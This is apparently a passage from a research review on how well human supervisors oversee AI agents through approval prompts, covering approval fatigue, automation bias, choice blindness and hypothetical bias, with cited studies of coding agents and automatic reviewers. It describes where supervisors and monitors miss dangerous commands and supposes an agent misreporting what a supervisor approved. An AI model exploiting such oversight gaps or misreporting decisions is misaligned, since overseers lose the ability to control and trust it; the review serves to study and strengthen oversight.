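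*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology company. In the second and third, participants judged finished answers, which is easier in one respect than approving a planned action because the result already exists.

The first experiment used Magentic-UI's ordinary display, a long list of steps with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

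The second experiment tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable, which is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

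The third experiment compared the ordinary display with a new one that linked the requirements and assumptions directly to the evidence. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong:

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

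Participants found errors faster with the new display, but they didn't find more. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They were also more confident in their mistakes with the new one.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the CCL than with the log. The two studies' results may differ by chance, as both studies were small, but another important difference is that the CCL's statements were always correct, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display repeated the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick.

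Users' greater confidence is poor evidence that a display works. For example, *DiLLS* (2026), which presents summaries of agents' behaviour at several levels of detail, raised users' average confidence in the failures they identified, from 3.42 to 4.50. That result alone doesn't show that users identified failures more accurately.

A visible failure seems to make people look more closely. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. They often missed defects that passed the automatic checks, while remaining highly confident, but readily recognised faulty code when a check failed. Before asking for approval, the harness could check whether each file on the shared drive has a backup and list those that don't in the prompt. That would give the supervisor a specific reason to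 look before clicking yes.

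## How repetition, wording and memory distort the answer

Even when a prompt is clear, the supervisor's answer to the same planned action can change with the number of prompts they have already answered, the wording of the question and what they remember of their earlier answers. People also tend to accept what a machine proposes.

### Approval fatigue

A very high approval rate can be a sign of approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time.

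A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, and if only one request in a hundred deserves refusal, a supervisor who judges every request correctly will approve 99%. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people read plans more closely, but they also have more reasons to reject a plan. For example, a user may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way.

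A better test includes a request that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic gave the same commands to Claude Code's automatic reviewer.

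The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the reviewer blocked 89%. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer missed. If the testers had checked everything the reviewer allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

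Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's performance stayed the same. Fatigue may explain that decline, but it can't explain why about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command near the start. The decline may also partly reflect who was answering, since people who quickly click through prompts reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

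The testers had no project of their own at stake, so they had little reason to protect the files. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this matters. It covers research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Nine studies found the bias, and the four that did not all had experts doing tasks that resembled their real work. Developers working on their own code would probably refuse more than 13.6% of such commands.

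Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, using obviously dangerous commands. Real mistakes can be harder to spot. The reviewer missed 17% of the 52 real cases in the company's earlier test, compared with 11% here. Willison accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't stay careful, but points out that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the harmful actions through.

### Approving without looking on real projects

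Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The seven types included running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords.

Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to do this than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Warning supervisors about the dangers is therefore unlikely to be enough.

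Some people turn off approval prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, 80 of which involved actions that ran under automatic approval.

A history of approvals is an unreliable guide to what a supervisor wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that supervisors may keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, rather than because they trust the agent more.

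### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic's main remedy for approval fatigue is to let the automatic reviewer handle most requests. To see how this works in practice, the company examined real sessions from May and June 2026, all of which its safety systems had flagged for review and which came from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those using the automatic reviewer. The manual sessions also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

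These percentages describe flagged sessions, and the rates among all sessions could look quite different. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and that 63 of each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, but flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 automatic ones, the results would be:

| | All sessions | Flagged | Seriously harmful | Harmful share of flagged |
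|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 100,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 6.3% |
| Automatic reviewer | 100,000 | 2,625 | 63 | 2.4% |

The two methods are equally safe in this example, but the flagged sessions show the same gap that Anthropic found. Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions it flagged under each method, so readers can't rule this out.

Users also chose which method to use. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow this advice, the manual sessions include more work in which a mistake would be serious, so serious harm would be more common in them even if people and the reviewer caught mistakes equally well. Randomly assigning users to the two methods and then grading a random sample of all sessions would avoid both problems.

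### Rare dangers among routine requests

A supervisor can also miss a dangerous request because such requests are rare. Psychologists have studied this effect in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

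If approval prompts work similarly, filtering out harmless requests should help in two ways. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and two of them are dangerous. If a filter allows 900 harmless ones, the supervisor answers 100 requests instead of 1,000, and the dangerous share rises from 0.2% to 2%.

Another remedy is to add test cases. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. It also increased false alarms.

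Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread test cases throughout the task instead and told participants after each one whether they had been right. Participants missed fewer rare targets, but mainly of the kind that appeared often in the test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that breast screening with inserted test cases was no more sensitive than double screening, a simpler method.

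A harness could occasionally show the supervisor a fake dangerous request and tell them immediately if they approved it. If Becker and colleagues' result applies here, fake deletion requests would do little to help supervisors notice a leak of confidential data, so the fake requests would need to include both.

Repetition also weakens warnings. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week field experiment in which people heeded permission warnings less and less over time. The decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing in appearance. *The Fog of Warnings* adds that people who get used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. Giving security warnings a different look, or requiring a different action to dismiss them, reduced this effect.

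*SoK* (2022), a review of research on phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing information), predicts that even warnings that keep changing will eventually lose their effect. It also describes an experiment in which people had to wait a few seconds before opening a link in an email. They fell for fewer fraudulent links, but the wait slowed their work. An approval prompt could impose a similar delay only for permanent deletions, so that the supervisor doesn't wait before routine commands.

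### The wording of the question

Supervisors may answer differently when a question about the same action is reworded. This matters most when a system learns from the answers, because that requires an assumption about what they mean. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether they could make people's answers fit a chosen assumption in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026).

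Participants learned how a delivery vehicle scores points on a grid, where each move loses a point, a coin earns a point, and reaching the destination earns 50. They then compared pairs of short paths taken by the vehicle. A learning system could interpret their choices as a preference for the path that earns more points along the way (the points model) or for the path that wastes fewer points compared with the best possible driving (the regret model).

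Suppose the vehicle starts 10 moves from its destination. One path goes three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins. The other goes three moves towards the destination.

| Path | Points earned on the path | Best possible final score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away, with two coins | −1 | −1 + 50 − 13 = 36 | 4 |
| Towards the destination | −3 | −3 + 50 − 7 = 40 | 0 |

Both models turn the difference between two paths into a probability:

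> P(person prefers path 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*S*₁ − *S*₂)))

*S* is the number of points earned on the path in the points model, and the negative of the regret in the regret model. The chance that a person prefers the path with the coins is 88% under the points model and 2% under the regret model. If the person prefers the direct path because it is better driving, a system that uses the points model may wrongly infer that they don't care about coins.

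The researchers tried to bring people's answers closer to each model's predictions by changing the information on the screen, the training or the question. They measured each model's fit by the probability it assigned to the answers people gave.

| What changed | Closer to the points model? | Closer to the regret model? |
|---|---|---|
| The screen showed each path's points or regret | Yes | Yes |
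| People learned to calculate points or regret | Yes | Yes |
| People had the same training, then judged a different game | Yes | No |
| Only the question changed | Slightly | No significant change |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage answers based on points, and which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage answers based on regret. The effects were small, even though they chose the words carefully.

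Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to move people towards a third model, which accounts for where the vehicle ends up. The answers instead became significantly more consistent with the regret model.

The experiment that changed the screen had about 40 people per group, but the other experiments had nine or ten. Each person answered up to 50 questions, so one participant's habits could noticeably affect a group's result. The evidence that information and training influence answers is therefore stronger than the evidence about wording alone.

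In most of the comparisons, a better fit also helped the system learn the scoring. In the original game, changing only the question produced reward functions that led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the neutral question. But training people to follow the points model made learning worse, even though their answers fitted that model better.

A developer can use the same remedy by deciding what the learning system needs to know and asking about that. For the clean-up of the shared drive, the supervisor could answer yes to "Did this clean-up free enough space?" and no to "Was this a sensible way to free space?" If the system treats every yes as approval of the method, only the second question gives it the right information, because it is about the decision rather than the result. The researchers in the experiment could check what the system had learned because they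 had set the scoring themselves, but a developer has no equivalent record of what the supervisor values.

### Forgetting one's own answer

People can fail to notice when someone misreports a choice they just made, which psychologists call choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this on the kind of comparison developers use to train reward models. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each pair. For some pairs, they then saw the chosen response on a new page and were asked to explain their choice.

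In four of the 20 cases, the page hid the response the person had chosen and showed the rejected one under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never reported one.

One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. It said that the planet Venus had become associated with the Devil. The response swapped in for it said that Lucifer was itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

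But people hadn't forgotten their choice in every case they failed to report. Wu used language models to compare each explanation with the two responses:

| What the person wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Reported that this wasn't their choice | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Gave only vague praise | 35.5% |

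In about a third of cases, people seem to have remembered something about their real choice even though they didn't object. The responses were also unfamiliar and didn't matter to them personally. In earlier experiments cited by Wu, people noticed 13% of swaps when choosing between faces, but 33% to 50% of swaps involving their moral and political attitudes. A supervisor would probably notice more often if an agent misreported a decision about their own files.

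Wu also studied how wrong answers affect reward models, using a program to reverse a random share of the labels in an existing set of 160,800 comparisons rather than training on the participants' swapped choices. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. But the models became much less decisive. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average difference between the smaller model's scores for the better and the worse response. For the larger model, halving this difference took about 33%.

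A developer who looked only at accuracy could therefore miss the damage. With half of the labels reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 responses was no better than choosing at random, yet the chosen responses' scores kept rising as the number of options grew. This failure is unsurprising, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. It mattered more which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the models' ability to tell good responses from bad ones, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences did much less harm.

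These results don't show that choice blindness corrupts ordinary training data, because a system that collects preferences records the click, and that record stays correct even if the person later forgets their choice. The danger is greater when an agent tells the supervisor what they decided earlier. Suppose the supervisor of the shared drive agreed to archive some interview recordings, and the agent later writes, "You approved deleting these." The supervisor might accept this and even give reasons for it.

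Wu suggests asking people how confident they are, checking their answers for consistency and having them state their criteria before they choose, but tested none of these. A harness could at least show the original request and answer from its own log, so the supervisor wouldn't have to rely on memory or the agent's account.

A language model used in place of the person has a different weakness. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake when they could see their earlier reasoning. But when Wu correctly described their choice and then urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

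### Agreeing with whatever is proposed

An approval prompt offers the supervisor a ready-made decision, and agreeing usually takes less effort than objecting. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how this difference in effort affected 2,784 people. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and had to say whether the figure was correct. (Scope 3 emissions are those a company causes indirectly, for example through its suppliers.) The researchers wrote the statements themselves and made some of them wrong.

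To reject a figure, half of the participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one. This second group rejected fewer figures. They let more errors through but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was almost the same as the first group's.

When a wrong approval would do far more harm than a wrong refusal, refusing should be as easy as approving. A prompt can include a box for changes or reasons, but the supervisor should be able to leave it empty.

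Two other possible remedies had little effect. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but the offer didn't improve accuracy. The researchers also made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, but this didn't change how people judged the rest. A supervisor who sees an agent make a few early mistakes may therefore be no more careful afterwards.

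The reviewer's attitude mattered more. People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors and were less accurate than sceptics. The type of error also made a large difference. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Even a sceptical supervisor may therefore approve deleting a folder if they don't know what it is for.

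Beck and colleagues presented every suggestion as coming from an AI, so their experiment can't show whether people would have agreed as often with a colleague's suggestion.

### Deferring to the machine

People may also give up a correct judgement because a machine disagrees. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

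| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, so expertise alone isn't enough protection. The experiment doesn't show how often a more accurate system would mislead them, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

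*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a smaller effect among members of the public and people at the US military academy at West Point. Participants first identified something themselves, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. In both groups, the measured rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was below 10%. The tasks were too different from reading mammograms for a direct comparison, but deciding first may have helped people resist wrong recommendations.

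*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. The method also makes over-reliance easier to measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which examines automation bias in pathology, describes a measure of how often wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgement. Without the first judgement, a researcher can't tell whether the advice misled the person or they would have made the same mistake alone.

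An ordinary approval prompt doesn't allow this because it begins with the agent's proposal. For a high-stakes clean-up, the harness could first show the supervisor the folders and ask which ones must stay. It could then reveal the agent's list and ask about any conflicts, such as the interview recordings if the supervisor marked them to keep and the agent plans to delete them. This takes more of the supervisor's time, and an important folder can still be lost if both the supervisor and the agent overlook it.

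## Whether stated approval predicts real decisions

Any method that relies on stated approval can wrongly predict a supervisor's real decisions, including one-step hypotheticals and permission systems trained on written scenarios. For example, a supervisor might tell the agent on Monday that interview recordings must stay on the shared drive, then click yes on Friday when a prompt asks for approval to delete a folder of them. A system that had learned from Monday's instruction would have predicted a refusal.

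Economists and psychologists have studied the same problem with purchases and moral choices. They measure hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would choose and what they actually choose, by giving people the same choice with and without real consequences. Using a separate group for each version shows whether the average answer changes. Giving both versions to the same people also shows whether each person's stated choice predicts their real one, but people may remember what they said and try to stay consistent with it.

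### What people say they would pay

To measure hypothetical willingness to pay, researchers can simply ask the most someone would pay for an item, such as a mug. To measure it with real purchases, they need a procedure that gives people no reason to name a false price. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes a lottery that does this. The person names a price, and the researcher then draws one at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the named one, the person has to buy the mug at the drawn price. Someone who values the mug at 8 does best to name 8, because they could end up paying 11 if they named 12, and could miss the chance to buy it for 6 if they named 5.

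Researchers then calculate a ratio:

> average amount people say they would pay / average amount they will pay when the purchase is real

A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio of 1.5 means that people overstate what they will pay by half.

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combines 83 comparisons from 28 such studies that used the same type of question in both versions. The ratios ranged from 0.76 to 25.08, with a median of 1.35 and a mean of 2.60. A few extreme results can pull the mean this far above the median. The common belief that people overstate their valuations by a factor of two or three fits the mean much better than it fits a typical study.

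Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2019), in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, repeated the exercise with more studies. Schmidt and Bijmolt covered only consumer goods and found a smaller bias:

| Studies combined | What people valued | Ratio of stated to real amounts |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Consumer goods and public goods, such as hunting permits or nature protection | Median 1.35, mean 2.60 |
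| 87 | Consumer goods and public goods | Median 1.41, mean 2.11 |
| 77 | Consumer goods only | Average 1.21 |

The estimates differ partly because the studies cover different goods. People have bought mugs and chocolate before, but few have paid separately to protect a forest. The estimates also depend on the method of averaging, as the gap between the medians and the means shows, and on a few unusual studies. Murphy and colleagues re-examined an earlier meta-analysis and found that one of its main conclusions depended on two results from a single study. That study had used one type of question for the hypothetical amounts and another for the real ones, which may have caused some of the difference between them.

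The bias also seems to grow with the amount at stake. By one of Murphy and colleagues' estimates, the ratio of stated to real amounts is about 1 when people state $10, 1.5 when they state $21.50 and 2 when they state $32.50. But their simplest model gives a ratio of 1.84 at only $7.18, so these figures aren't reliable enough to convert stated amounts into real ones. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because a study in which people happen to state high amounts will have a high ratio. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more bias for expensive products. They had predicted this because a person's budget doesn't limit what they can say they would pay.

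Researchers agree less about what else affects the bias. For example, Atozou and colleagues compared six earlier meta-analyses and found that two linked private goods to significantly less bias, while another linked them to significantly more. Murphy and colleagues point out that no theory explains hypothetical bias well enough for researchers to know which factors to include in their models.

### Averages and individuals

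A ratio of averages can't show whether any one person's statement is reliable. Suppose 100 supervisors say in advance whether they would approve a certain kind of clean-up, and 80 say yes. Later each of them gets a live prompt for that clean-up. Here are two possible results:

| | Answers shift but still predict | Average holds but answers don't predict |
|---|---|---|
| Said yes, then approved | 50 | 64 |
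| Said yes, then refused | 30 | 16 |
| Said no, then approved | 0 | 16 |
| Said no, then refused | 20 | 4 |
| Total who approved live | 50 | 80 |

In the left column, stated approval is 80% but actual approval is 50%, which is a large hypothetical bias. The stated answers are still useful, because everyone who said no also refused in the real decision, while 63% of those who said yes approved. An agent could therefore check only the stated approvals.

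In the right column, 80% of supervisors say yes and 80% approve, so comparing the averages would show no bias. But the approval rate is 80% both among those who say yes and among those who say no, so a supervisor's answer doesn't help predict their decision.

A developer also can't tell the two cases apart by the share of matching answers, which is 70% on the left and 68% on the right. The developer has to compare the live decisions of people who said yes with those of people who said no.

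### One mouse or five

Moral psychologists have tested whether stated judgments match real behaviour on average and whether they predict what individuals do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) asked students to rate how appropriate it would be to harm one victim to save several in each of ten imaginary dilemmas similar to the trolley problem.

One or two weeks later, 192 of these students came to a laboratory one at a time. Each saw a cage with five mice and a cage with one, both wired to a shock machine. The experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. In fact, no mouse received a shock. Another 83 students rated the ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button.

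In the laboratory, 84% of students pressed the button, while only 66% of the second group, who were given a hypothetical version, said they would. The hypothetical group was therefore about twice as likely to say they would not press it as the laboratory group was to leave it unpressed (34% against 16%).

Bostyn and colleagues measured prediction with odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that students who were more willing to harm one victim in the ten dilemmas were also more likely to choose the button. The ratio was 2.14 for the written mouse dilemma, which was statistically significant, and 1.35 for the real one, which was not. However, students who were more willing to harm one victim in the ten dilemmas did feel less doubt and discomfort about the real decision.

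No student faced the mouse question both as a hypothetical and as a real choice, so the experiment can't show whether someone who said "I would press" would have pressed. It shows only how well ratings of other dilemmas predicted the choice. The second group answered the mouse question straight after the ten dilemmas, while the laboratory group had a gap of at least a week. The gap alone could have weakened the connection between the laboratory group's ratings and their choices.

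In *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, Evans and Brandt (2019) found no significant difference between the two odds ratios. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the experiment was too small to determine whether they differed. They still considered it good evidence that the ten dilemmas didn't predict real behaviour, because it had a 97% chance of detecting a connection as strong as the one in the written version. However, the experiment leaves that question open, because a rough calculation from the published result gives a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the real decision's odds ratio, which includes both 1 (no connection) and the 2.14 from the written version.

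The students also doubted that the shocks were real, saying on average that they had been 55% certain no mouse would receive one. Bostyn and colleagues found that the results didn't depend on how sceptical a student was, but for many students the "real" decision was still partly hypothetical.

### Predicting an action and judging it

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, object that Bostyn and colleagues never asked for a moral judgement about the mice. The written question, "Would you press the button?", asked people to predict their own behaviour. Someone can think that pressing is right but still expect to freeze. Most research on trolley problems is about moral judgement, so Colman and colleagues argue that it would be no less valuable if it failed to predict behaviour.

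They also ran their own experiment, which had the opposite result. Participants could click a switch so that one child rather than five in a Ugandan orphanage lost a meal.

| Choice | Said they would act | Acted when it was real |
|---|---|---|
| Shock one mouse to spare five | 66% | 84% |
| Take one child's meal to save five meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Take one child's meal to save five meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

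People acted more often than the hypothetical answers predicted in the choice about mice and less often in the choice about meals, so hypothetical bias in moral choices has no fixed direction.

Bostyn and Roets replied that the two experiments differ in important ways. The mice were in the room and seemed about to suffer, whereas the meals were an extra benefit that the experiment had provided, and the children would lose them weeks later on another continent. Bostyn and Roets didn't directly answer the objection about moral judgement, but they suggested joint research that would measure both behaviour and judgements of appropriateness.

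In another version of the meals experiment, participants either clicked a switch or dragged a photo of the single child into the path of the threat. People were more likely to judge clicking the switch permissible, but the researchers found no significant difference in how often people carried out the two actions. Judgements of what was right were still related to what people did. Colman and colleagues think hypothetical moral judgements probably have some power to predict behaviour.

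The same distinction applies to questions about an agent's actions. A supervisor who is asked "Would you approve deleting this folder?" has to predict their own decision, while one who is asked "Is it acceptable to delete this folder?" has to judge the action. A supervisor could find the deletion acceptable and still expect to refuse it, perhaps because they would rather not explain it to a colleague. A developer who wants to predict whether supervisors will click "approve" should ask them that, without assuming that the answer is also a judgement of the action.

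Colman and colleagues, drawing on the economist George Loewenstein, suggest that people in a calm state underestimate how strong feelings will affect their choices. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who answers questions about deletions on a quiet afternoon may not anticipate how they will feel when the drive is full and a deadline is an hour away.

### Shocks to human volunteers

A later experiment replaced the mice with people and the fake shocks with real ones. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024) reports on 438 participants, and an expanded version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), reports on 794 across two studies. Participants again rated imaginary dilemmas first. Two weeks later they met three volunteers with electrodes on their wrists. Two would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant chose to have the third shocked instead.

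This time, answers to the imaginary dilemmas did predict behaviour. The expanded version describes the prediction as moderate, while Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". These studies had several times as many participants as the mouse experiment, so they are better evidence that hypothetical answers contain some information about real choices. They don't suggest that those answers reliably predict a particular person's decision.

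Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. One explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before."

According to Bostyn, a participant's first choice didn't help predict the second. Two thirds of participants still made the same choice twice, which can happen just because one option is popular. If 77% of people choose that option each time, whatever they chose before, then 35% will switch (0.77 × 0.23 + 0.23 × 0.77) and 65% will repeat their choice.

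People who switch may still have stable values. Someone who cares about fairness has a good reason to choose differently once two of the volunteers have already suffered. On the shared drive, a supervisor might approve deleting the design team's old files in March but refuse in April because the team has already lost enough. A system that recorded only the file type and the answer would treat these decisions as contradictory.

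*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) recruited 301 people who had answered ordinary trolley problems four to five years earlier and compared those answers with new ones. In the new version, the trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonuses instead of killing anyone. Each person made 15 choices, knowing that the researcher would pick one scenario at random and pay some participants according to it.

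Dickinson classed people as utilitarian if they always chose to lose the fewest lives or bonuses. Those who had been utilitarian in the earlier hypothetical questions were about 13 percentage points more likely to make utilitarian choices with real bonuses, after adjusting for age, sex and several other traits. The link is notable for lasting years, but only a dollar was at stake for each person, so it may not hold for serious decisions.

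### Correcting the bias

Researchers have tried three main ways to bring stated answers closer to real decisions. One is to warn people that others tend to overstate what they would pay, a method known as cheap talk. Another is to ask people how certain they are and count only the confident answers. The third is to make the answer consequential, for instance by telling people that it may affect whether a project goes ahead.

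Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, examined 131 studies and found that each of these methods significantly reduced the bias. Atozou and colleagues give the size of the difference for corrections as a group:

| | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Without a correction | 2.52 | 1.58 |
| With a correction | 1.42 | 1.08 |

A median of 1.08 is close to no bias. But the table compares different experiments, and those that used a correction may also have been newer or better designed, so the correction may not explain all of the difference. In one of Murphy and colleagues' models, corrections significantly reduced the bias, but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers replaced a variable for student participants with one for group settings. Atozou and colleagues found that corrections worked better for private goods than for public ones.

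Counting only confident answers can correct the predicted approval rate without identifying which supervisors will approve. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 supervisors say yes and 50 later approve. If 50 of those 80 are very sure and a developer counts only them, the predicted rate is exactly right. But if only 40 of those 50 later approve, the system wrongly predicts approval for ten supervisors and refusal for ten others. These 20 errors matter more than the correct total when an agent has to decide about one supervisor's folder.

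The evidence on question format is less consistent. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options or answered yes or no to a price than when they named an amount. Penn and Hu also found less bias in choice experiments, in which people choose between alternatives that differ in several ways. Schmidt and Bijmolt found the reverse for consumer goods. The bias was about 10 percentage points higher when researchers inferred a price from people's choices between products than when they asked about the price directly.

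This conflict arises partly because Murphy and colleagues classify a yes-or-no question about a price as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt classify it as a direct question. Approval prompts are yes-or-no questions, so the finding about choices between products provides little evidence about them.

Carrying out one of the answers is a stronger way to make them all matter. Schmidt and Bijmolt describe experiments in which people make many product choices and then have to buy according to one of them, picked at random. Participants don't know which choice will count, so they have a reason to make each one honestly. An agent could ask a supervisor about 50 possible deletions and say that it will act on one answer, picked at random, so that each answer has a 2% chance of taking effect. The agent should use only deletions that someone can reverse, because a careless yes could otherwise destroy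 a file.

### What carries over to an agent's actions

The methods carry over to approving an agent's actions much better than the numbers do. A ratio of 1.35 describes amounts of money and can't sensibly be applied to a yes or a no. Even the direction of the bias is uncertain. People overstate what they would pay partly because they can name an amount without handing over the money. A hypothetical approval question loses no files and delays no work, whichever answer the supervisor gives. In a live decision, fear of losing files could make a supervisor more cautious than they said they would be, and wanting to finish the task could make them less cautious.

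Studies of payments also treat the real decision as the correct one. Murphy and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and it is reasonable when someone spends their own money after thinking about it. It is much less reasonable for a supervisor answering the sixtieth prompt of the day. If that supervisor said last week that recordings must be kept and now approves deleting them, the earlier statement may better predict what they would decide after reading the list of what would be deleted. Correcting stated approvals to match live clicks would then also reproduce the supervisor's inattention.

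Earlier studies of AI agents can't supply the missing comparison between stated approval and real decisions. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study and Anthropic's testers judged different requests under different conditions, so the gap between their approval rates doesn't measure hypothetical bias. Wu and colleagues tested their permission system only on stated approvals, so it could be less accurate on live decisions.

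Researchers could test this directly by asking supervisors whether they would approve specific planned actions, then having an agent propose the same actions during the supervisors' ordinary work some weeks later. The written question and the live prompt would need to show the same details, or the effect of a change in wording could be mistaken for hypothetical bias. A staging area like the one in YoloFS could hold the agent's changes so that a wrong approval did no lasting damage, although supervisors who knew about it might take the decision less seriously.

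The researchers would then report how much the overall approval rate changed between the written questions and the live prompts. They would also compare how often people who had said yes in writing approved the live prompts with how often people who had said no did. They would also need a group of supervisors who received only the live prompts. If that group approved at a different rate, the written questions had changed people's later decisions.

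## Whether approval tracks what the supervisor wants

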